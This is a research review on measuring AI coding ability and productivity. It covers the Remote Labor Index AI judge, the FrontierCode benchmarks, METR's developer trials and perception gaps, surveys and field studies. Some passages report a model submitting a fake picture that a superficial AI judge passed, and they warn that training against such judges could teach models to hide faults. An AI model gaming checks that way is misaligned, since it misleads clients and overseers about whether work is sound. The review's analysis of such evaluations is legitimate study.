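Because human review is expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent to judge work on the Remote Labor Index. The agent opened the AI's and the freelancer's work in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about 3% of projects by four older agents, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators passed.

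They then used the same judge on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the human evaluators 8.33%. The judge overstated the models' success by factors of 2.9 and 2.3, but it still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

A judge that ranks models correctly is good enough for choosing a model but not for forecasting a date. The success rate rose about 2.5-fold between the older agents and Opus 4.8 when people graded the work, and about sixfold when the judge did. Someone who extrapolated the judge's scores would have expected automation much too soon. The judge's error therefore affects the growth rate in this case, although the evidence covers only two new models. METR could not establish whether the same was true of its code reviews.

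The Center says the problem arose because the judge was bad at using professional software. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, for example, the judge had to open the 3D model. Newer models produce more work that looks right at first glance, so a judge that checks it only superficially makes more mistakes. The AI reviewer in the July setup may have added to the error, since work that passes one AI reviewer may be more likely to pass another, whether or not a client would accept it.

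### Whether feedback would close the gap

Each agent in METR's 2026 study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. The human patches used for comparison were finished versions that the projects had merged. METR does not conclude from the study that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks that better prompting and other ways of drawing out the models' abilities could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards.

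This reply is convincing for faults such as missing documentation, which a reviewer can point out in a sentence. It is less convincing when the code doesn't solve the problem, because discovering that may be most of the work. Each round of human review also takes time, so the gap still limits how much labor an agent saves unless an AI can do the reviewing. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI reviewer improved its agents' freelance projects, but most still fell short of what a client would accept.

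Training could also close the gap. Test scores may exceed acceptance rates because models are trained intensively on tasks that a program can check. In its 2025 study, METR suggested that the gap would be less likely to last if AI judges could provide a good training signal for qualities that tests miss. The Remote Labor Index experiment is a reason for caution, because a model trained to satisfy a judge that overlooks hidden faults could learn to produce work that contains them.

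Human standards may also change. Documentation and tidy formatting might matter less once AI systems maintain most code. METR considered this somewhat unlikely, because such practices become more useful as projects grow, whether people or AI systems do the work.

### FrontierCode and the latest scores

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether maintainers would merge a patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers created tasks from their own projects and wrote down what a patch would need for them to accept it. They spent over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential requirement. Otherwise, its score also depends on less critical qualities, such as style and readability.

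In one task, the agent had to route every warning message in a program through a single new function. For multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The program's output was correct, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each message would go there. The maintainer had made it an essential requirement that all warnings go through the function, so the patch failed.

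The benchmark also provides evidence on METR's suggestion about prompting. Agents receive the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style along with the task, so many failures occur even when the model has been given those rules. However, the agents don't receive a reviewer's comments to act on.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, introduced larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that a competent developer would infer. For example, an agent told about a bug in one part of the code should also find and fix the same bug elsewhere. The leading models scored about 10 points lower than on version 1.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 falling from 54.6% to 45.5%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Models that looked similar on the easier version evidently differ a lot in how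 well they handle larger tasks with unstated requirements.

The best score since then is Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Because a patch scores zero unless it meets every essential requirement, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have met them all. The models in METR's 2026 study reached about 33% even after adjustment, mostly on smaller changes, so acceptance has probably risen a lot since 2025. Spending more on computation does not always raise the score. Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum effort setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

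FrontierCode only approximates a maintainer's decision. Maintainers wrote the requirements, but programs and a language model apply them to each patch, so the errors that affected the Remote Labor Index's judge could occur here too. Cognition tries to prevent this by having each task's author write deliberately bad solutions to see whether they pass. The standard may also be stricter than that of real projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the merged code. A score of 49.1% would be easier to interpret alongside a score for the merged human code, since METR's maintainers turned down 32% of such code.

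FrontierCode 2.0 is too new to show a trend, but scores on the original version give some indication of whether the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work is growing. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores on both kinds of benchmark for two models from the first half of 2026. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses only tests, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, a difference of 11 points. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, which includes maintainers' requirements, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%, a difference of 16 points. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the difference between 80.3% and 29.3% does not measure the acceptance gap, and broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may have left little room for further gains. Still, the improvement was larger on FrontierCode, whereas a steadily widening gap would produce a larger improvement on SWE-Bench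 Pro.

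## Self-reported and measured time savings

Even when a maintainer accepts AI-written code, prompting the AI and checking its work can take longer than writing the code by hand. Most figures for the time AI saves come from asking its users, so forecasters who use coding uplift as an anchor depend on how well people can judge it. In 2025 METR compared such judgments with measured times and found that experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

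### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks first, they could not appear more productive just by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing more lines. On tasks that allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246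 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

METR estimated the effect with a regression:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which adjusts for difficulty. The percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. A plain comparison of average times shows a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder.

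Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts who knew the study's design had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts who also knew it had predicted 38%. The developers' estimate afterwards was about 40 percentage points too favorable. They thought they had worked at 1.25 times their normal speed but had worked at about 0.84 times, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5.

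The participants were reasonably good at judging tasks in general, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the biggest savings.

METR (2025) was more confident in the perception gap than in the slowdown, because the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but stays far from what the developers believed. Even if AI had lengthened tasks by only 2%, the developers' estimate afterwards would have been 22 percentage points too favorable.

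### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other nine.

Over-optimism is one of the five factors. AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it, so developers who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it. They also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The size and complexity of the projects made mistakes more likely. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Finally, the models lacked undocumented information, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to keep older software working.

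One participant, Domenic Denicola, maintains jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. He found that the agent repeatedly ignored the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighboring folders. It also got stuck on simple jobs such as sorting filenames alphabetically. One performance problem he expected to solve in 30 minutes took over four hours with AI, though he cautions that he overestimated some tasks and underestimated others, both with and without AI.

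METR found little sign that timekeeping errors explained the result. Developers reported their own hours, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports. Developers also mostly used the leading models of the time. It is unclear whether they knowingly traded speed for comfort. After the study, 69% of them kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued it.

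The developers were experts working on mature projects, which limits how far the result applies to other programming. Later models could fix the tools' unreliability and lack of context, so the 19% slowdown is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR's follow-up trial in late 2025 suggested a speed-up, although METR considers the trial's data unreliable.

### Experience with the tools and the size of the sample

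The most common criticism was that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor properly. More than half had never used it before the trial. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that the participants were still learning to use them. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI.

Nate Rush, who co-led the study, replied that earlier trials had found speed-ups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than the participants in this one. The expert forecasters also knew how little experience the participants had, and still expected large time savings. More practice might bias the comparison in AI's favour, because developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. But Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test.

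Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers inexperience the best counterargument but thinks this lack of improvement still needs explaining. Denicola doubts that inexperience mattered much, since he found agent mode easy to learn. Quentin Anthony, who worked 38% faster with AI, blamed developers' habit of treating language models "more like a magic bullet" than like tools, rather than a lack of skill (The Decoder, *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster*, 2025). Inexperience may explain part of the slowdown, but one fast developer with over 50 hours of practice is too little evidence that it explains most of it.

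METR accepts that mature projects were a hard setting for AI, and that developers starting a new project might have gained a lot. But experts working on code they know well are more relevant to forecasts of the Automated Coder than beginners writing a small program from scratch.

In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the statistician Ben Recht (2025) objects to METR's analysis. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so practice or tiredness on one task could affect the next. The regression also assumes that AI changes everyone's speed by the same proportion. METR's alternative calculations gave similar results, and no developer reported saving AI tasks for times of low energy, but METR could not rule out that some did. With only 16 people, the trial is also weak evidence about programmers in general, however many tasks each person completed. These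 points weaken the 19% figure much more than they weaken the perception gap, and Recht himself concludes that people are far too optimistic about the gains.

### Why people misjudge the time AI saves

People estimate how much time AI saved by comparing the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI. Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that they misjudge the time with AI rather than the time without it, even though they observe only the former.

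In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked some people to predict how long 24 short tasks would take, such as finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note, and had others do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o. Predictions for working alone were accurate, at 99 seconds compared with an actual 94. Predictions for working with AI were too low, at 43 seconds compared with an actual 86. The predicted saving was therefore 56 seconds, while the actual saving was about 8, which was not significantly different from zero. METR's developers similarly overestimated, by a small amount, the time they would need without AI.

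People may be mistaking less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion study by the same group, found that AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale without reducing average completion times. Denicola similarly says that AI made repetitive work more engaging and felt like a speed-up, but he doesn't think the work went faster. The experiments support this explanation only loosely, because their tasks took less than five minutes and people made their predictions in advance.

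*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) reports that developers at NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector organization, felt more productive with AI, but that activity across 703 code repositories did not rise significantly. This is weaker evidence of a gap between perceived and measured productivity than METR's trial, since developers can become more productive without making more changes to the code.

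People sometimes underestimate how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which developers completed a standardized task 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. The task was simple and self-contained, so AI may have helped more than they were used to. The size and direction of the error evidently depend on the work, so no single correction will suit every survey.

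### How the error affects a forecast

Overstating uplift by a constant factor only shifts the forecast date, just as a constant discount on time horizons does. If uplift grows by 50% a year, overstating it by a factor of 1.5 makes the forecast exactly one year too early. If the overstatement factor rises by 20% a year, reported growth of 50% corresponds to true growth of only 25%, and uplift doubles every 3.1 years rather than the reported 1.7. If people become better at judging their uplift over time, reported growth understates true growth.

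Even if people overestimate the time saved by a constant number of percentage points, they overstate the speed uplift by a larger factor when the reported uplift is higher. At a reported uplift of 1.25x, an error of 40 points overstates the uplift by a factor of 1.5. A reported uplift of 3x corresponds to a 67% cut in time. If the true reduction is 40 points smaller, the uplift is 1.4x, and the report overstates it by a factor of 2.2.

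Some evidence suggests that the error could grow. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had to use AI on two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. They also became less likely to recognize that working alone was faster. However, the experiment covered a single session, and months of practice might have a different effect. The error could also shrink. People misjudged their savings most on the easiest tasks, where AI slowed them down, so their reports may become more realistic as AI takes on longer work. METR's trial and the Copilot trial used different tools, people and tasks, so comparing them cannot show which way the error is moving.

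### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about speed uplift, meaning how much faster they completed their tasks, and value uplift, meaning how much more valuable their work was. The median speed uplift was 3x. For value uplift, METR asked three questions:

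- how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI;
- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR intended the questions about time and fraction of value to be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably. The wording of a question can therefore change the answer considerably, even when people describe the same month's work.

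For one version of the question, respondents also estimated their value uplift a year earlier and a year later. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. METR collected all three figures at once, so the increase may not reflect a real trend. People who believe that AI is improving quickly will tend to remember a lower uplift and predict a higher one, whatever happened to their work. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their predictions match what they later report.

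The 1.3x for March 2025 is close to the speedup the trial's participants expected at about that time, though AI was slowing them down. If respondents overstated their uplift in 2026 by the same factor of 1.5, the 2x would shrink to about 1.3x. That correction is only illustrative, because it applies one group's error in estimating speed to another group's estimates of value.

METR's own staff reported lower value uplift than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the perception gap and corrected for it. They might also have overcorrected, or AI might help less with their work. If knowing about the gap lowers people's answers, reported uplift could fall as the finding spreads, even if AI is helping more.

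METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of value uplift of 10x or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Two others described agents doing things METR doubted the agents could do. One seemed to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The remaining two had given too little information to judge. A check of seven extreme answers cannot show how far off the median is.

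The sample may overrepresent people with strong views on AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR recruited others through its staff's contacts and social media. METR removed ten responses with many inconsistencies, but the consistent responses could still be inaccurate.

Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds a difference of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest and lowest results, with self-reports and vendors' figures at the top and independent measurements at the bottom. It attributes the difference between Anthropic's staff survey and METR's trial to method alone because both involved AI models from 2025, but the people and their work also differed. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later,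 so some of the difference may reflect better AI.

### Estimating the time without AI from transcripts

Researchers can also ask a language model how long the work would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR tried this on 5,305 January 2026 transcripts of seven colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o summarized the agent's actions, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results by hand. Deng told GPT-5 to ignore failed work and time spent setting up the agents. To estimate the time people had spent, she counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several agents were running.

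The seven people had time savings factors (estimated time without AI divided by time with it) from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's early-2025 trial was not designed to measure the effect of running several agents at once, so it might have missed gains from working this way.

Deng treats the factors as a soft upper bound on uplift. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the work it doesn't speed up. If someone codes four times faster for half the day and spends the rest in meetings, the overall factor is 2.5x. AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. Deng examined eight of one person's code changes and found that this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Those hours all count as savings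 only if the person would have spent them without AI.

The model's estimates are also rough and probably too high. Deng compared them with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two to three of the human figures, and usually higher. The model assumed an experienced engineer with full context, but METR's staff often specialize in the work they do and may be faster. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, all gave figures below the model's. If people generally overestimate their savings, the true figures could be lower still. Counting only periods with a typed message may miss long stretches of reading, which would also inflate the time-savings factor.

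Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch had three models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change, and took the median. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they contributed. The table shows the share of those days with at least 12 or 24 hours of estimated work.

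| Period | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–mid-June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody who sleeps can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the rise from 2% to 8% in the share of days with that much work suggests that AI was helping more. But the 2% represents only two days, and most of the increase came in 2026. Epoch does not know how many hours the engineers worked, so it cannot calculate an uplift. The estimates are also uncertain. For the median change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the medians were double the true values, the 8.2% of days would contain at least 12 hours of unaided work, which a person could do in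 a very long day.

Epoch considers the results only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The models estimated the effort needed to reproduce the exact code that contributors added, and AI may write more code than a person would for the same purpose. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast size of the task, although this could have been chance. Epoch's instructions to judge complexity and not just length should limit the problem, but if AI-written code has become more elaborate, the estimates could rise faster than the time saved. Deng suggests checking the transcript method against a randomized trial. Repeating that check as models improve would show whether the estimates are too high by a constant factor or a growing one.

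## Whether field trials stay valid as AI tools improve

A randomized trial can check estimates based on surveys or transcripts only if the trial's result still applies. Each trial measures how particular tools affect particular workers on particular tasks. The result may not hold for other workers or tasks, which researchers call a problem of external validity. It may also go out of date as the tools improve after the data is collected.

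METR found that AI slowed developers down in early 2025, but the participants were experts on mature projects and the tools are now old, so the result may not hold for other developers or current tools. More varied participants would make the result apply more widely, but it would become outdated just as quickly.

METR was worried about external validity as early as August 2025, when it warned that readers might take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not generally capable or useful. However, it had recently found that models could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

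### How far AI moves between a trial and its citation

METR collected the data for that trial between February and June 2025 and published the result in July. *Vibe Coding* still cited it in August 2026 as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it reviewed.

METR's time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Counting from mid-April 2025, the middle of the data collection, gives:

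| Point in time | Months elapsed | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, July 2025 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.6-fold |
| Citation, August 2026 | 16 | 3.8 | 14-fold |
| December 2026 | 20 | 4.7 | 26-fold |

METR published quickly, so most of the staleness comes from people continuing to cite the result. Academic papers can already be out of date when they are published. One trial of a coding assistant at Microsoft ran from September 2022 to April 2023, but the full paper is dated June 2025. Even at the older estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, nearly four doublings passed between the end of the trial and the paper.

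Counting doublings of the time horizon shows how much AI tools have changed, but only another trial can show how much their effect on developers has changed. A 14-fold increase in the time horizon, for example, does not mean that the effect grew 14-fold.

### METR's late-2025 trial

METR began such a trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, with a median of ten years' experience. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again decided at random whether developers could use AI on each submitted task.

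METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

If the two trials were independent, the estimated speed uplift would have risen by a factor of about 1.45 from the first to the second, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.05 to 2. Forecasters cannot treat this as a growth rate, because the first estimate covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the ten who returned.

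METR called the data an unreliable signal. It thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that people were nevertheless posting the 18% figure as a finding that AI boosts productivity.

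### Who and what the trial missed

METR's main concern was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lacked the developers who expect the most from AI. If they also gain the most, the trial underestimates the average uplift.

Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured uplift too low, if developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most.

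METR had meanwhile cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The lower pay compensated developers less for giving up AI, so it probably drove away more of the same people and strengthened the same bias. METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, but it cannot separate that effect from the effect of the simultaneous pay cut.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it was.

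Measuring how long tasks took was a separate problem. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its code, and works on something else during the 45 minutes that the agent runs. The task takes 15 minutes of labor but an hour in total. Recording the full hour would make AI look four times as slow as recording only the labor. Developers who run several agents at once face this choice repeatedly, and METR considers their recorded times unreliable.

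Developers also told METR that AI changed the kinds of task they attempted, and that the finished work differed in code quality, tests and documentation. These differences could bias the result either way. The measured time saving could understate AI's benefit if the code has more tests, or overstate it if the code is careless.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds for these developers. That is plausible, since the refusals and the withheld tasks would both bias the estimates downward if the developers' expectations were at least roughly right. But METR's earlier trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them on average.

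### How much the missing work could change the result

An independent reanalysis of METR's published data suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. When the reanalysis also let the effect vary between developers, it estimated a 25% saving for the one who benefited most.

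The reanalysis then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the most favorable ones in the data, which raises the overall saving to about 20%. However, the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose a cutoff that produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals. The missing tasks could also lie outside the range in the data, as a task that shrinks from 20 hours to two would.

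A rough calculation limits how much uplift the trial could have missed among developers who took part. Suppose AI reduces time by 4% on the tasks that new recruits submitted and halves it on those they withheld. If the withheld tasks would take up a quarter of their work time without AI, the overall uplift is 1.18x. For it to reach 3x, the median speed uplift in METR's survey of technical workers, withheld tasks would have to make up about 65% of that time even if AI did them instantly. METR judged that selection affected only a minority of tasks. The trial could therefore have missed a substantial effect among participants, but probably not a threefold one. The calculation does not cover developers who refused to join, who may gain much more.

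### Company trials of earlier tools

Larger trials avoid some of these problems, but most tested much older AI. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed three experiments with GitHub Copilot, which at the time only suggested code as a developer typed.

- Microsoft offered it to a random half of 1,746 developers from September 2022.
- Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers from July 2023.
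- An anonymous electronics manufacturer gave it to 3,054 developers in random order during September and October 2023.

The researchers counted pull requests (proposed code changes). Developers who adopted Copilot because of the offer completed 27% more pull requests per week at Microsoft, 18% more at Accenture and 54% more at the manufacturer. Only the Microsoft result was statistically significant. The combined estimate is 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, so the 95% interval is about 6% to 46%. Accenture had abandoned another experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

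The Microsoft trial ended early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and tried to get access to them. METR's problem with refusals therefore has a precedent in April 2023, when the tool could only complete code.

For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task in June and July 2024, which was to add a logging service to unfamiliar code. Half of them could use three AI features in their code editor. The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for experience and coding hours, the researchers estimated that the AI features cut the time by 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. They warned that the true effect would be a "moving target" as the tools improved.

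The contrast with METR's first trial is partly about external validity, because Google's engineers worked in unfamiliar code, while METR's participants had worked on theirs for years. METR's trial came later and used newer AI but still found a slowdown, so the age of the tools cannot explain the difference.

Evidence from outside programming is older still. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant that a company introduced in 2020 and 2021 to suggest replies to its customer-support agents. Cui and colleagues report its effect as a 14% rise in productivity. The company gave some agents access before others, though not at random. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* reports that less experienced workers gained more in both customer support and the Copilot trials. The average effect in either setting would therefore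 be a poor guide to the effect on senior staff at an AI company, even if the tools had never changed.

### Field evidence on coding agents

Newer evidence comes mostly from studies without random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They used the records of engineers who used neither tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would otherwise have merged. Through the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

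Adopters chose to use the tools, so they may have differed from other engineers in ways that affected their output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that adopters were already increasing their output faster than other engineers. The check does not rule out that adopters started using the tools just as a busy period began. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

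The 24% gain is what command-line agents added to existing AI, because by 2026 the engineers in the comparison group already had Copilot in their editors, including a version that worked as an agent. AI tools may therefore have improved since Microsoft's autocomplete trial three years earlier, even though that trial found a similar gain of 27%. If the two gains multiplied, engineers with both tools would merge 1.57 times as many pull requests as engineers with no AI, although no one has tested that. As AI spreads, trials increasingly compare new AI with slightly older AI, so their results understate the total effect.

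Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, applied one method to several generations of tools. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they matched each person who adopted a tool with someone similarly active a year earlier. Their main outcome was commits, the small bundles of changes developers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% in 2022. Agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 109% in 2025, and agents that work alone added another 34%. Together the three generations raised commits by about 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

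The study also shows a measured effect becoming outdated. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect leveled off in mid-2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The effect did not rise among early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same during the period. The rise therefore seems more likely to have come from a better model than from practice, although the data cover only a few weeks with the new model.

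The sizes of these effects are less certain than their upward direction. Demirer and colleagues consider their autocomplete estimate, a 36% increase in commits, consistent with the Copilot trials, but the trials' 26% increase was in pull requests. For commits, the trials found a 14% increase with a standard error of 10 points, which puts 36% just outside the 95% interval. The same method shows a 23% gain from Docker, a packaging tool that contains no AI. Some of that gain may be real, but people may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the estimate. The effect of agents varied from 217% for the least active quarter of developers to 62% for the most active quarter, who are probably more like full-time professionals.

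The table shows how much METR's time horizon has grown since each study of developers, using assumed doubling times of 210 days through 2023, 185 days in 2024 and 4.2 months since then.

| Study | Tools in use | Effect of AI | Doublings by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | September 2022–December 2023 | 26% more pull requests | 8 to 9 |
| Paradis and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 21% less time | 6 to 7 |
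| METR's first trial | February–June 2025 | 19% more time | About 5 |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) | About 3 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January–April 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | About 2 |

A trend line through these results would be meaningless, because the people, tasks and outcomes changed along with the tools. Even the newest study predates current models by about two doublings.

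Most of these studies also measure only individual developers. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains in this data persisted until May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. A trial that times one person's tasks would miss the extra work for colleagues.

### Other ways to run a trial

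METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. More people may accept a few days without AI than several months, and researchers could publish before the tools change much. But behavior in the first days can be misleading. In the GitHub data, commits rose 259% in the first week after people adopted coding agents, more than twice the lasting effect. Developers who already use AI daily would instead have to adjust to working without it. If they are out of practice, a short trial would exaggerate AI's benefit.

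Assigning everyone the same task, as Google did, stops participants from holding back the work where AI helps most and makes times easier to compare. But it is less realistic, since a task that people new to the code can finish in an afternoon needs little of the knowledge that METR's developers had built up over years. Google also counted the task as complete when the code passed its tests, which is a lower standard than a maintainer's approval.

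Researchers could instead assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have no reason to choose tasks according to whether they might have to do them without AI. However, METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part and that the results would be less precise. For example, the Copilot trials included almost 5,000 developers and still had a standard error of 10 points. Halving that error would take about four times as many people.

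Another proposal is to keep a fixed set of tasks with known human completion times, and have people attempt them with each new generation of AI. No one has to work without AI, because the comparison times already exist. Testing about 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for specialist work. But tasks with old human timings are becoming too easy, and once AI can do them alone, they show little about what people and AI can do together.

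Researchers could avoid the old timings by comparing people using the newest model with people using the previous one, on newly written tasks. This would measure how fast uplift is growing, which matters more for forecast dates than its level at any one time. If each generation cut completion times by 20%, four generations would cut them by 59%, for a cumulative uplift of 2.4x. Errors would also compound, so overstating each generation's uplift by 5% would overstate the total by 22%. Overstatement is likely because AI companies train each new model on the kinds of task that engineers currently do and that are easy to grade, and researchers would find those same tasks easiest to include.

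## What a productivity multiplier means

Even a trial without any of these problems would produce a number that people could interpret in several ways. "AI makes us 4x more productive" might mean that this week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It might also mean that, without AI, the company would need staff who work four times as fast to do equally well. The first claim can easily be true when the second is far from true.

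### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People change what they do once AI makes some tasks cheaper, so a comparison of times depends on which list of tasks it uses. METR distinguishes three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time that a typical day's tasks took before AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the time that a typical day's tasks now would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
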